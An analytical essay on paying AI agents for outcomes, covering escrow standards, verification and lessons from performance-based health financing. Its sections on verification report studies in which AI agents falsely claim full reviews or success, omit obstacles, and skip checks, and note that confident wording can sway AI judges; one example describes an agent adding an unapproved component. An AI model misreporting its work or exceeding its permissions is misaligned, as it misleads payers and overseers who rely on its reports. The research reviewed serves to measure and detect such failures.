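Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gives a fair reason for charging for handoffs. Some payers want a human to approve a subscription change or a disputed charge, and an agent that gathers the facts first saves that person time. The payer would owe nothing for that work if outcomes were defined only as solved or unsolved.

Because a planned handoff earns as much as a full resolution, the rule also removes the provider's reason to keep a shopper talking to the agent, but it removes the reward for completing the last and often hardest step too. The payer also pays twice, once for the handoff and again for the employee. Zendesk charges nothing for an escalated conversation, however much its agent contributed, so it still has a financial reason to avoid handoffs. A reduced fee for a useful handoff would be a compromise, but it would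 add another category for the parties to dispute.

Paying for partial work also makes a provider's income steadier, but Dijkstra describes a trade-off between predictable payment and a real incentive. Donors prefer easy indicators partly because of this trade-off. For example, the World Bank's own evaluators found that some of its early results-based programmes paid for routine actions. Dijkstra thinks the trade-off disappears when the recipient is a commercial firm, because the payer and the firm do not depend on each other as a donor and a poor country's government do.

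Software contracts suggest that payment unrelated to results survives as a guaranteed minimum. Many providers want one because they have to pay their staff and computing bills whether or not their agents succeed. Fin's base plan for other companies' help desks costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, and unused ones expire. A payer that gets five resolutions in a month pays $9.80 for each. In another of Deloitte's examples, a retailer pays $1 million a year for access to a fraud-monitoring agent and $3 for each fraud it blocks. If the agent blocked 100,000 frauds in a year, 23% of the payment would depend on results.

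### Bigger rewards and more distortion

Dijkstra's third trade-off is that a stronger incentive encourages effort but also makes gaming more profitable. The problem is worst when the work has many parts and quality is hard to measure.

In sales conversations, for example, the payer owes $9.99 when Fin decides that a potential customer meets the payer's criteria and passes the person to the sales team, and $0.99 when Fin decides that the person does not meet them. The payer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, and the provider earns $9 more if Fin accepts a borderline case. The payer's sales staff then spend time on a poor prospect. There is no evidence that Fin favors accepting borderline cases, but charging the same price for either decision would remove the incentive to do so. It would also remove the reward for finding good prospects, which would be a loss for the payer.

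### How long to wait

A longer wait catches more failures, but it delays payment and includes more contacts about unrelated problems. Intercom charges for Fin after a short silence and cancels the charge if the shopper returns to the conversation, with no stated time limit for the return. Zendesk waits three days before it decides, and there is no later cancellation in its description of the tiers.

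Neither the 24-hour nor the 72-hour wait depends on when the shopper can discover a mistake. If an agent says on Monday that a parcel will arrive on Friday, the shopper has no reason to complain before Friday. The waits end on Tuesday and Thursday, so a wrong date passes both. Starting the wait on the promised delivery date would be better than choosing a longer fixed period.

The cancellation clause also has a gap, as pointed out by evidueMaker, who was considering building an auditing product. The clause applies only if the shopper returns to the same conversation. If the shopper phones, emails or opens a new chat instead, the charge stands. Another contributor to the thread suggested matching records by customer across all channels, counting repeat contacts within 72 hours and again within seven days, and reading a sample of them to separate old problems from new ones.

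### Would it have happened anyway?

Attribution means determining how much of a result the agent caused. Some shoppers would have found the tracking page themselves, and some parcels would have arrived before the shopper wrote again. During the photo firm's outage, many clients would have stopped writing once engineers repaired the server, and each conversation Fin had answered would have counted as an assumed resolution.

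Suppose an agent resolves 67 of 100 conversations, but 20 of those 67 problems would have gone away without it. The agent added 47 resolutions. At $0.99 for each of the 67, the payer spends $66.33, or about $1.41 for each resolution the agent added. That may still be cheaper than human support.

Gavi deals with this by paying for increases in the number of vaccinated children, measured against a baseline. A store could set a baseline by sending a small random share of shoppers to its ordinary help page and counting how many never contact the store again. The result is more useful for negotiating the price than for disputing individual charges, because it is hard to tell what any one shopper would have done without the agent. Some of the shoppers sent to the help page will also get worse service.

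### A weak and a strong definition of a refund

A refund is a good candidate for outcome payment. Dijkstra finds that the trade-offs between influence and relevance and between predictability and incentive hardly matter in sectors such as water and energy, where the chain is short and the result is tangible. A refund has both features, because the right amount either reaches the shopper or doesn't. A weak definition of the outcome can still trigger payment to the agent when no refund was made. In evidueMaker's thread, Yusef Syed noted that a shopper may leave happy after reading that a refund is on its way, whether or not the refund went through.

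The strong version below takes two ideas from Deloitte, which are to list ineligible cases in advance and to pay only if nobody reverses the result within a set period. The other terms and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible cases | Any conversation about a refund | Requests with a valid order number, excluding suspected fraud and other exceptions agreed before the month begins |
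| Success | The agent says that it has dealt with the request | The agent applies the store's written policy correctly, whether it approves or refuses |
| Evidence | The text of the conversation | For approvals, a payment record showing the right amount; for refusals, the order record and the policy |
| Waiting period | 24 hours after the last message | 14 days after the payment or refusal |
| Return of the shopper | Cancels the fee only in the same conversation | Cancels the fee on any channel if it concerns the same refund and the agent was at fault |
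| Employee steps in | The fee is still due | No fee if the employee corrected a mistake; a reviewer reads a sample of these cases |
| Planned handoff | Full fee | 30% of the fee, if the employee can use the agent's work |
| Attribution | Every silent shopper counts | Excludes refunds that the store's system would have issued automatically |

Suppose the store receives 1,000 eligible requests in a month. The agent tells 800 shoppers that it has dealt with their request, and none of them replies within a day. Under the weak definition, the store owes 800 fees. But 40 of those refunds never went through, another 30 broke the policy or were for the wrong amount, and 50 more shoppers phoned because the agent had misled them about their refund. The strong definition leaves 680 full fees. Leaving handoffs aside, a provider that needs $800 to cover its costs would have to raise its price from $1.00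 to about $1.18. The store's bill would stay the same, but the provider would now earn $1.18 for each of the 120 failures it prevented, instead of nothing under the weak definition.

Paying for correct refusals matters as well. If the provider earned a fee only for refunds it issued, it would have a reason to approve every request, since the store pays for the refunds. But a shopper whom the agent wrongly refuses may leave, and the payment records will show nothing unusual. To catch those mistakes, someone has to check a sample of refusals against the policy.

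## Holding and releasing the money

Even when success is well defined, somebody has to hold the money while the agent works and the verifier checks the result. Fin and Zendesk charge their customers afterwards, which works because the sums are small and both sides expect to keep doing business. Strangers have a harder problem, because whoever pays or works first may get nothing in return.

The usual solution is escrow, in which the payer hands the money to a third party or locks it in a program before work starts. A rule agreed in advance then determines whether the provider receives the money or the payer gets it back. Escrow guarantees that the money exists and that neither side can take it alone. It does not check whether the work succeeded, so if the verdict on the work is wrong, the money goes to the wrong party.

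### How ERC-8183 works

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard escrow rules for Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. The proposal, published in February 2026, was still a draft in late November. It calls the payer the "client" and the verifier the "evaluator".

Suppose a store wants an unfamiliar agent to translate 500 product descriptions for $200. The store creates a job, names a translation firm as the verifier and sets a deadline. Once both sides accept the price, the store locks the $200 in a smart contract. The agent does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the files. If the translation firm approves the work, the smart contract pays the agent.

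| State of the job | What has happened | Who can act next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The payer has created the job | The payer can lock the money or cancel |
| Funded | The smart contract holds the money | The provider can submit work; the verifier can reject the job; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Submitted | The provider has handed in its work | Only the verifier can approve or reject; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
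| Completed | The provider has the money, minus any fees | Nobody |
| Rejected | The payer has back any money it locked | Nobody |
| Expired | The payer has its money back | Nobody |

The provider's main protection is that the payer cannot withdraw the money once the job is funded. But the payer chooses the verifier and may choose itself. In that case, the store could read the translations, reject them and recover its $200. One group building on the draft wants to assign verifiers partly at random to prevent such favouritism, according to the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum.

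An early commenter in the *ERC-8183* thread asked why payers cannot release the money themselves, which would be faster when nobody disagrees. Under the draft, a satisfied payer still has to wait for the verifier unless it is also the verifier. Letting every payer approve work but not reject it would speed up ordinary jobs without putting the provider at risk.

### If the verifier never answers

If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger a full refund to the payer. The provider then earns nothing, as it would after a rejection, even if its translations were excellent and the store already has them.

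In the published code, an approval sent after the deadline still counts if nobody has claimed the refund, so the result can depend on whether the approval or the refund request arrives first. The payer can attach a program, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps. A faulty or malicious hook can block approval until the deadline, but no hook can block the refund. The published code reduces this risk by accepting only hooks that an administrator has approved.

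In the *ERC-8183* thread, the operator of Sentinel, a service that rates agents' reputations, raised the problem of verifiers going offline. The operator proposed that the verifier post its verdict to a second program, after which anyone could trigger the payment. This would help if the verifier goes offline after reaching a verdict, but not if it never reaches one. For that case, the payer could appoint a program as verifier and have it turn to a backup well before the deadline.

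### Who uses it

The draft seems to have had very little use as of May 2026. In the *ERC-8183* thread, the developer of CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, reported running a version with real money since April on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. It was still in beta, and the developer recommended keeping less than $100 in each wallet until an outside audit.

Another group ran five small jobs with mock dollars, using two companies that took turns as provider and verifier. Two jobs expired because a script had set a two-hour deadline, which was too short for people to evaluate the work. The verifier rejected a third because it could not retrieve the files. The other two succeeded, including a repeat of the rejected job. None of the three failures was caused by the quality of the work.

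The software development kit *erc8183 0.5.0* also lists a contract on Monad, another blockchain. This shows that someone has deployed the code there, but not that anyone relies on it.

### Proof of a verdict and proof of the steps

ERC-8183 lets the verifier judge by any method. Other designs from 2026 specify what evidence must exist before money moves.

Under *VCAP* (Stone, 2026), a marketplace holds the money, and the verifier sends the marketplace a digitally signed verdict of pass or fail. VCAP is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the organisation that develops internet standards, and it will expire in March 2027 unless Stone renews it. The signature proves which verifier sent the verdict and that nobody has altered it, but the verdict can still be wrong. For example, one standard check looks for an expected phrase on a web page. If the payer ordered a working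 booking system, a page that only displayed the words "booking confirmed" could pass. The provider can also include an instruction in its delivery message to skip the automated check, so that the provider vouches for its own work.

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) requires proof that the agent carried out the task's steps. For a typical purchase, a cryptographic tool produces receipts for the agent's exchanges with AI models and websites. Secure hardware can also confirm which program ran. The escrow releases the money if this evidence meets conditions set in advance. Purchases under $10 get a lighter check, and those over $1,000 need more witnesses or extra hardware evidence. The receipts make it hard to invent a purchase that never happened, but they don't show that the agent bought the right thing, a check the paper leaves to future work.

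*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a 100-watt laptop charger costing at most $60. The agent buys a 65-watt charger for $45 from an approved shop. The user ends up with the wrong charger even though they authorised the purchase, the payment is valid, the shop ships exactly what the agent ordered, and every receipt is genuine.

Someone can catch this mistake only by comparing the product with the original request, and only if the contract mentions 100 watts. If the agent also drafted the contract and wrote "65 watts", the purchase would pass. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that their design cannot guarantee against such an error.

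### Stronger evidence and stricter terms

RAILS grades evidence by strength. From weakest to strongest, the grades are an agent's unsupported word, its signed statement, independent receipts and statements from witnesses, records from secure hardware, and mathematical proof. The parties agree on a minimum grade, and a verifier that relied on anything weaker loses its vote.

In an invented example, a company agrees to pay an agent $1,500 to fix a payment bug but forbids it to add outside software components without approval. The agent fixes the bug but also adds an unapproved component. An AI judge loses its vote because it relied on the agent's report that all was well. The agent's provider receives $1,300, and the company keeps $200 to cover removing the component.

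However, an automatic check of the component list, rather than the grading rule, caught the violation. Four of the other five verifiers, including a human engineer, also passed the work. Grading can keep weak evidence from triggering payment, but a verifier can still draw the wrong conclusion from strong evidence, as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that requires a mathematical proof for every action. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000 and allows only hotels that an appointed AI model rates at least 7 out of 10. Before each booking or payment, the agent has to prove that the action will keep to these terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.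 Once the agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place, the Airlock releases a €300 fee without asking the family.

This protects the agency from a family that refuses to pay after getting what it ordered. But a valid proof doesn't help if the contract's terms are bad. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but mistakenly omits the requirement that their dates match, so an agent could satisfy every term and still deliver an unusable trip. Under the travel contract, the family also gets a refund if the consulate refuses the visa, even if the agency made no mistakes, so an agency would probably charge more to accept that risk.

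### Paying when the agent breaks a rule

Refunding the fee doesn't repair any damage the agent caused. If an agent that earns a dollar per task deletes a customer database, a one-dollar refund is little help. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose that the provider lock up a reserve to compensate users when its agent breaks a stated rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside an approved list.

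A user who suspects a violation files a claim and puts down a deposit. The provider sends its log of the agent's actions to an independent verifier, which compares the log with fingerprints recorded earlier to detect changes. If the log shows a violation, the user gets the deposit back along with the promised compensation. If not, the provider keeps the deposit.

Hua and colleagues tested the method on 709 benchmark runs that contained violations and detected at least one violation in 63.6% of them. Detection rose to 79.8% when they changed some of the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts in a fixed format. False alarms occurred in about 7% of the runs without violations.

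The results for customer service, the main market for outcome payment, were much worse. In simulated airline and retail conversations, the method caught 18% of the runs with violations when it used ordinary records, and 60% when it used the better ones. It did well on another benchmark, where attackers tricked agents into actions such as sending money to the wrong account, because those actions leave clear traces. But a shopper's agreement to a change is often recorded only in the conversation, where a simple program can't reliably check it.

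An agent can follow every rule and still fail at its task. This kind of compensation could therefore supplement outcome payment, but it could not replace checking the outcome.

| Design | What the evidence proves | Tests reported | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAP | A known verifier issued this verdict | None | The verifier's judgment, and the marketplace if it chooses the verifier |
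| TessPay | The agent took the recorded steps | None, only imagined attacks and uses | That those steps produced what the payer wanted |
| RAILS | The verdict used evidence of the agreed grade | 180 synthetic cases, with nine AI models as judges | The verifiers' honesty about their evidence, and their judgment |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Each action keeps to the formal terms | Computer-checked proofs of the theory; no practical trial | The tools' reports about the world, the appointed AI model and the wording |
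| Verifiable Agent Insurance | A recorded action broke a stated rule | Benchmark runs and 16 trial claims on Base | The verifier, and the provider's installation of the recording software |

### Disputes and deadlines

ERC-8183 has no appeals, which makes borderline verdicts risky. ThoughtProof, a company that offers AI verification, described a trial in the *ERC-8183* thread in which two of three AI models approved a piece of work. Their agreement score of 0.667 fell short of the required 0.70, so the system rejected the work. The company admits it has not calibrated these thresholds against real results. It later set a higher threshold for rejections because a provider cannot contest them.

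Platforms can add their own dispute procedures. The operator of Clawplaza described a panel of AI agents that settles disagreements using the platform's own records, with no human able to overrule it. This may be quick, but a provider has no recourse if those records are wrong.

RAILS allows an appeal. In the $1,500 example, either side has 24 hours to challenge the verdict with new evidence, which sends the case back to the verifiers. If they cannot reach a sufficiently confident verdict, a human arbiter joins them. The payment has to remain reversible until the appeal period ends. That is difficult on a blockchain, where the recipient can move the money immediately, so it is safer to keep it in escrow there. Like the waiting periods for support conversations, the appeal period should start only when the payer can discover a mistake. For the charger, that is on delivery.

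The rule for missed deadlines determines who bears the loss. ERC-8183 refunds the payer, so the provider bears the loss. Under VCAP, if the verifier hasn't answered within the time limit (30 minutes by default), the money stays in escrow and a human has to decide. The draft sets no time limit for that decision, so both sides may wait indefinitely. In Hua and colleagues' design, a provider that doesn't produce its log within three days loses the claim.

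A sensible principle is that whoever can cause the delay should bear the loss. Hua and colleagues' rule follows this principle, because the provider holds the log and could otherwise win by withholding it. ERC-8183's refund is reasonable if the provider never submits work, but harder to defend if the provider submitted on time and a verifier chosen by the payer failed to respond.

### What waiting costs the provider

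Providers also have to finance every delay in payment. A provider that spends $1,000 a day on computing and staff, and waits 14 days for payment, needs $14,000 to keep going. If it has only $7,000 and cannot borrow, it can spend just $500 a day and has to turn away half its work, even if every job is profitable. A large company with the same costs could easily cover the $14,000.

Deposits tie up even more of the provider's money. In the RAILS coding example, the provider also locks up $500 as security for the $1,500 job. Ten such jobs at once would tie up $5,000, in addition to the costs the provider has not yet recovered. The payer's money is also tied up from the moment the payer funds the escrow.

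Clinics in performance-based financing also have to cover their costs while they wait for a verifier. A clinic that spends $3,000 a month on drugs and wages and waits three months for its fees needs $9,000 from another source. If it can't find the money, it may run short of drugs and then deliver fewer of the services that earn the fees. A provider of AI agents can scale back its computing quickly when cash runs low, but a clinic has to keep paying its nurses.

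One remedy is to match the wait to the risk. RAILS would pay immediately for cheap, routine jobs and hold the money longer for expensive or irreversible ones. Another is to split the payment. If the provider in the first example received 80% after one day and the rest after 14, its average wait would be 3.6 days, and it would need about $3,600 instead of $14,000. The payer would then need a way to recover the early payment if the work turned out bad. A payer who uses the provider regularly can deduct it from the next bill, much as Intercom cancels a charge when a shopper returns to the same conversation. A payer dealing with a stranger would need a deposit from the provider, which would tie up some of the cash the early payment was meant to free.

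## Checking that the outcome happened

Escrow depends on judging accurately whether the outcome happened. Health schemes have had to make this judgment for two decades, and many check a clinic's claims more than once.

*Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman, 2019) describes three typical layers of checks. Supervisors from the district or province visit every facility monthly or quarterly and compare the services it reports with its registers. A district team also assesses the quality of care once a quarter. An independent organisation then carries out counter-verification at a sample of facilities, rechecking the records and sometimes tracing patients to ask whether they received the services.

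These checks have rough counterparts for agents. Suppose a store pays for each refund its agent completes.

| Evidence in a health scheme | Counterpart for the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's reported total | The agent's report that it made the refund | Any false claim |
| Registers, checked monthly | Logs of the agent's actions, and automatic tests | Entries for things that never happened |
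| Quality visit, each quarter | Inspection of the store's payment system | Harm that leaves no trace there |
| Interviews with patients | Asking shoppers whether the money arrived | Anyone who doesn't answer |

The quality visit matches least closely. A birth that took place last month leaves little to inspect, so the visitor assesses the clinic in general. A refund stays on record in the payment system, where the store can look up the exact transaction it is paying for.

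There is little evidence on which layers of verification are worth having. Vergeer, Heard and colleagues (2016) compared six countries for the World Bank in *Verification in results-based financing for health* and noted that there was little documentation of the link between verification methods and their results.

### What an agent's own report is worth

The easiest evidence to get is the agent's own statement that it has finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve AI models five file-review jobs, such as looking for security flaws in a billing program, and recorded which files the agents opened. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it. The final reports were misleading in about four fifths of those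 incomplete runs. Agents claimed a full review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers made the jobs large and tedious after simpler ones failed to produce false claims reliably. But payers are also least likely to check large, tedious jobs by hand.

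An agent can do most of a job well and still report a success that never happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". It had sent the changes to the wrong place, so they never reached the proposal the user wanted updated. Of the unfaithful claims in the paper's collection, 69.3% overstated success.

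Agents wrongly claim failure much less often than they wrongly claim success. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compared the claims of robot-control agents with an independent verifier's results in three setups, with 75 attempts in each. The agents claimed success on 27 of the 99 failed attempts, but claimed failure on only two of the 126 successful ones.

Some agents declare success so often that the declaration is almost worthless as evidence. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks altered to be harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every run complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of runs complete, but more than half of the runs they declared complete had also failed.

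Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check for behaviour the developer did not intend. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that even the unchanged scores are bad news, because tests become more misleading as models improve and take on harder work.

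The Codex result suggests that a provider can make its agent's reports more honest if it wants to. But under outcome payment, the provider loses a fee when its agent admits failure, so the payer can't assume that the provider will make the reports more honest.

### Good records of doubtful operations

A clinic's registers are better evidence than its totals, but the clinic's own staff write both. *A results to action framework for community verification* (Gorman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a complete record proves, using a programme in Zimbabwe. The programme paid the health organisation Population Services International and its clinic staff for each voluntary male circumcision, which lowers men's risk of catching HIV. Staff received this money on top of a basic wage. The programme first paid based on the paper records, then reduced later payments if a check failed.

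Verifiers worked in four rounds and earned a daily rate. They looked for the records of 36,877 reported circumcisions, mostly from the busiest sites, and found 94% sufficiently complete. A complete record had ten items, including the patient's address and consent and the signature of whoever performed the operation. The verifiers then chose about a tenth of the complete records at random and looked for the patients, visiting the community up to three times.

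Interviewers spoke to 55% of the 3,676 patients they sought. Of those interviewed, 17% gave answers that did not match the record. About 7.5% said they had never been circumcised, and another 9.5% gave an implausible date, district or method.

The interviews cannot establish whether the patients the verifiers failed to reach were real, which creates more uncertainty than the mismatched answers do. If all of those patients were invented, only 45% of the sampled records had a patient who could confirm the record. If they were all real, and the only false records were those of men who denied having the operation, 96% of the records were genuine.

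Sites that scored well on the records check did no better in the patient interviews. The correlation between a site's scores on the two checks was −0.03, and the checks agreed on whether a site had over-reported by 10% or more at only 43% of 136 sites. The verifiers interviewed only about 15 patients per site, which may explain part of the mismatch. Still, a payer could not have used the cheaper records check to predict the interview results.

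Many programmes never carry out the expensive check. Gorman and colleagues found ten published verifications that gave figures, and in six of them payment apparently depended on records alone.

An agent's log can mislead in the same way as a complete register. In one of the altered web tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an online purchase. The researchers intercepted its request and sent back a forged message that the return had succeeded. The agent declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Its log would accurately show the request it sent and the confirmation it received, but only the order system could show that no return existed.

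### Looking at the system and asking the person served

Checking the order system would have caught that failure, and many tests of customer-service agents measure success this way. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which a program compared the final state of the database with the correct one. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks. For example, an agent might confirm a $686 refund when the database contained none.

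In telecom tasks the figure was 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the result independently, for instance on a phone that the agent was helping to repair. Advani treats the idea that such checks reduce false claims as a hypothesis, because only one setting, with 15 false claims, allowed them, and it differed from the rest in other ways too. If the idea is right, involving the customer prevents false claims as well as detecting them.

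The final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examined successes in retail tasks and kept only those in which the agent had also followed the required procedure. GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%. A store that cares whether the agent confirmed a shopper's identity before changing an address has to check that separately.

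Asking the shopper is easier than tracing a patient in rural Zimbabwe. The store has an email address it has already used, and few people are embarrassed about a refund. Many will still ignore the message. Gorman and colleagues recommend cutting payment when a patient contradicts the record, but being cautious when nobody can find the patient, since the clinic may not be to blame. The same rule would suit shoppers. If a store asks 200 shoppers, and eight of the 80 who reply say the money never came, it can refuse to pay the fees for those eight refunds. It can't be sure about the 120 who didn't reply, but it can look up their payments. The verifiers in Zimbabwe had no equivalent check for missing patients.

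### When the verifier's figures don't hold up

The first verifier can also be wrong. In Côte d'Ivoire, three national agencies count services each month at about 2,400 primary care facilities and 120 hospitals, and health officials assess quality each quarter. Since 2020, an international firm has re-examined a sample of their work. *Counter-verification in performance-based financing* (Kiendrébéogo, Bediakon and colleagues, 2025) reviews the firm's reports from 14 missions.

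The programme accepts a gap of up to 10% in either direction between the first count and the second. The average gap ranged from 6.1% for assessments of the verification agencies' own performance to 22.5% for the number of services at hospitals. The hospitals' gap was 32.3% in the first of the 14 missions and was within the limit in only one. Primary care facilities met the limit for the number of services in four missions, and neither they nor the hospitals improved steadily.

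Poor archives were a main cause. Facilities had no trained archivist and too few shelves, and the missions found documents on floors and in corridors. Each employee filed papers in their own way, so a record could be impossible to find when that person was away. The first missions, which began in 2020, also had to look for paperwork on services from as far back as late 2016.

The study relies on reports from the firm that did the checking, and several of its authors had carried out, commissioned or funded that work. Two researchers who had not taken part in the work did the analysis. A more basic limitation is that the second count may be wrong. If a clinic treated a patient and then lost the page recording the treatment, the first verifier may have counted it correctly, while the second would have found no record of it.

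An agent's logs cost little to keep, but if a provider deletes them after seven days, it will have no record of a refund that the shopper disputes on day ten. The contract therefore has to set how long the provider keeps its logs, and the payer is safer keeping its own copy. As with missed deadlines, the provider should bear the loss if its log is missing, and the payer should bear it if the missing record was in the payer's database.

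### Error or fraud

Gaps and mismatches show that something is wrong, but not why. In Zimbabwe, verifiers saw the same signature on several patients' consent forms, addresses in demolished housing, and "21 Harare Street" in a village with no streets. Three saw nurses filling in forms with no patients present when the inspection team arrived. Most of the verifiers suspected that staff had made up data, but they had no hard evidence.

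There was evidence that some patients had lied. Some schoolboys had signed their own consent forms under false names after their parents refused, and other patients lied because they wanted privacy. There was also an innocent explanation for some of the complete records of men who had not had the operation. Staff often filled in most of a form in advance, and some patients then left. The verifiers disagreed about whether staff had later completed the remaining fields by mistake or on purpose.

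Repeated over-reporting points to a lasting problem rather than chance, but it doesn't show whether the cause is dishonesty or poor bookkeeping. Grover and colleagues compared a year of reports from 140 clinics in Zambia with the clinics' registers. In each quarter, between 15% and 23% of clinics claimed services worth at least 10% more than their registers supported. Six clinics did so in all four quarters. If over-reporting had been random across clinics each quarter, the expected number would have been about 0.2.

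A payer can withhold the fee for a false claim without knowing why it was false, because no fee is due either way. The cause matters when the contract also punishes false claims, for example by making the provider forfeit a deposit, called a bond. The test used by Smyth and colleagues would work well in a contract. It counts a report as an overclaim if the agent's own record contradicts it, whatever the agent or its developer intended.

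Billing errors that all favour the provider are weaker evidence of dishonesty when the bills rely on an agent's reports than in ordinary bookkeeping, where honest mistakes should go both ways. The robot-control agents made 27 errors in their own favour and two against in a benchmark, where there was no invoice to inflate. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this bias may come from training that rewards reports which sound successful. A provider can therefore send inflated bills without meaning to, but if it keeps billing on the agent's word after a payer has shown it the pattern, it does so knowingly.

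### How often automatic tests are wrong

Software is the easiest work to test automatically, yet estimates of the tests' reliability vary widely. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 AI-written bug fixes that passed the tests but differed from the reference answer, and found only four (1.85%) were wrong. It also reports a figure of 6.5% from another sample of 101 programs. Both samples used problems from programming contests, where organisers write tests specifically to catch wrong answers.

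*AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) reports far worse results for tests that AI tools wrote. Its method approved 57% of 245 wrong fixes, and two competing tools approved 81% and 88%. The method's tests checked only whether the reported bug was gone, so a fix that left the program broken in some other way could pass. The method also rejected 19 of 151 correct fixes, or about 13%.

The 1.85% is the share of passing fixes that were wrong, and the 57% is the share of wrong fixes that passed. On the first measure, AutoCodeSherpa's method scores 51%, because it approved 140 wrong fixes and 132 correct ones. A seller whose agent rarely writes wrong fixes could quote a low figure on that measure even if its tests catch almost none of them.

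*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) concludes that no single rate is enough to evaluate a correctness check. It recommends recording how many wrong fixes the check catches, how many correct ones it keeps, how many cases it can't decide and what it costs. A correct fix can still be badly written, and these tests are not designed to detect that.

### How often language-model judges are wrong

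When work has no clear test, a language model usually verifies it by reading a record of what the agent did. Most comparisons show high agreement with human judgment. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions. *EVIDENT* (2026) reports 88% to 92% agreement for three judges of agents that operate programs through the screen, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 86% to 95% for phone tasks. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with their judge's final verdict in 43 of 50 cases.

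An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's errors are wrong approvals or wrong rejections. If an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches no failures. Judges also reject good work. On phone tasks, they relied too much on the last screenshot and missed changes that the screen did not show, such as a deleted database entry.

Outcome payment also gives the judge harder cases than most of these comparisons do. A provider has no reason to bill for a failure that its agent admits, so the judge mostly has to tell real successes from false claims of success. Advani tested five models on that task, measuring how often a judge found a randomly chosen false success more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best result was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise the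 best score.

The judges took confident language as evidence of success. They rated conversations that ended with phrases such as "successfully processed" as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the database showed. A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of past cases scored 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%.

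Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it is better suited to choosing cases for a person to review than to deciding payment. Rewriting failure messages in a confident tone changed about a fifth to a quarter of verdicts, for both the classifier and the judges. A provider could exploit this. The models Advani tested as judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. Newer ones may do better, but they would still have only the conversation as evidence.

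### What the errors do to the bill

How much these errors cost depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let p be the agent's success rate, a the rate of false fails among successful tasks, and b the rate of false passes among failed ones. The share of payments that goes to failed work is

(1 − p)b / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

Suppose a verifier rejects 5% of successful tasks and approves 10% of failed ones. If 60 of 100 tasks succeed, it approves 57 of them and four of the 40 failures, so four of 61 payments, or about 7%, go to failed work. If only 20 tasks succeed, it approves 19 of them and eight of the 80 failures. Eight of 27 payments, or about 30%, then go to failed work, even though the verifier's error rates are the same.

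The table holds the false-fail rate at 5%. Its last column uses the false-pass rate of AutoCodeSherpa's method, and two of its rows use success rates on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

| Agent's success rate | Share of payments for failed work, at 2% false passes | At 10% | At 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 45% | 80% | 96% |
| 20% | 8% | 30% | 71% |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 3% | 13% | 46% |
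| 60% | 1% | 7% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1% | 6% |

The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human evaluators did. If the human evaluators were right, at least 65% of the judge's approvals were for failed work, even if it wrongly approved only one in eight of the failures. Outcomes are therefore easiest to verify when agents usually succeed. A payer who wants protection from an agent that usually fails needs a much stricter verifier.

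False fails have little effect on the share of payments that go to failed work. With a 20% success rate, removing them lowers that share from 30% to 29%, whereas cutting false passes from 10% to 2% lowers it from 30% to 8%. False fails matter more to the provider, because each one is a job it completed and was not paid for. Making the verifier stricter will usually cause more of them, and a provider that expects them will raise its price.

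The total bill can look right even when individual payments are wrong. In the example with 60 successes, the payer makes 61 payments, because the three false fails offset most of the four false passes. With 20 successes, the payer makes 27 payments, so at $1 per payment each real success costs $1.35.

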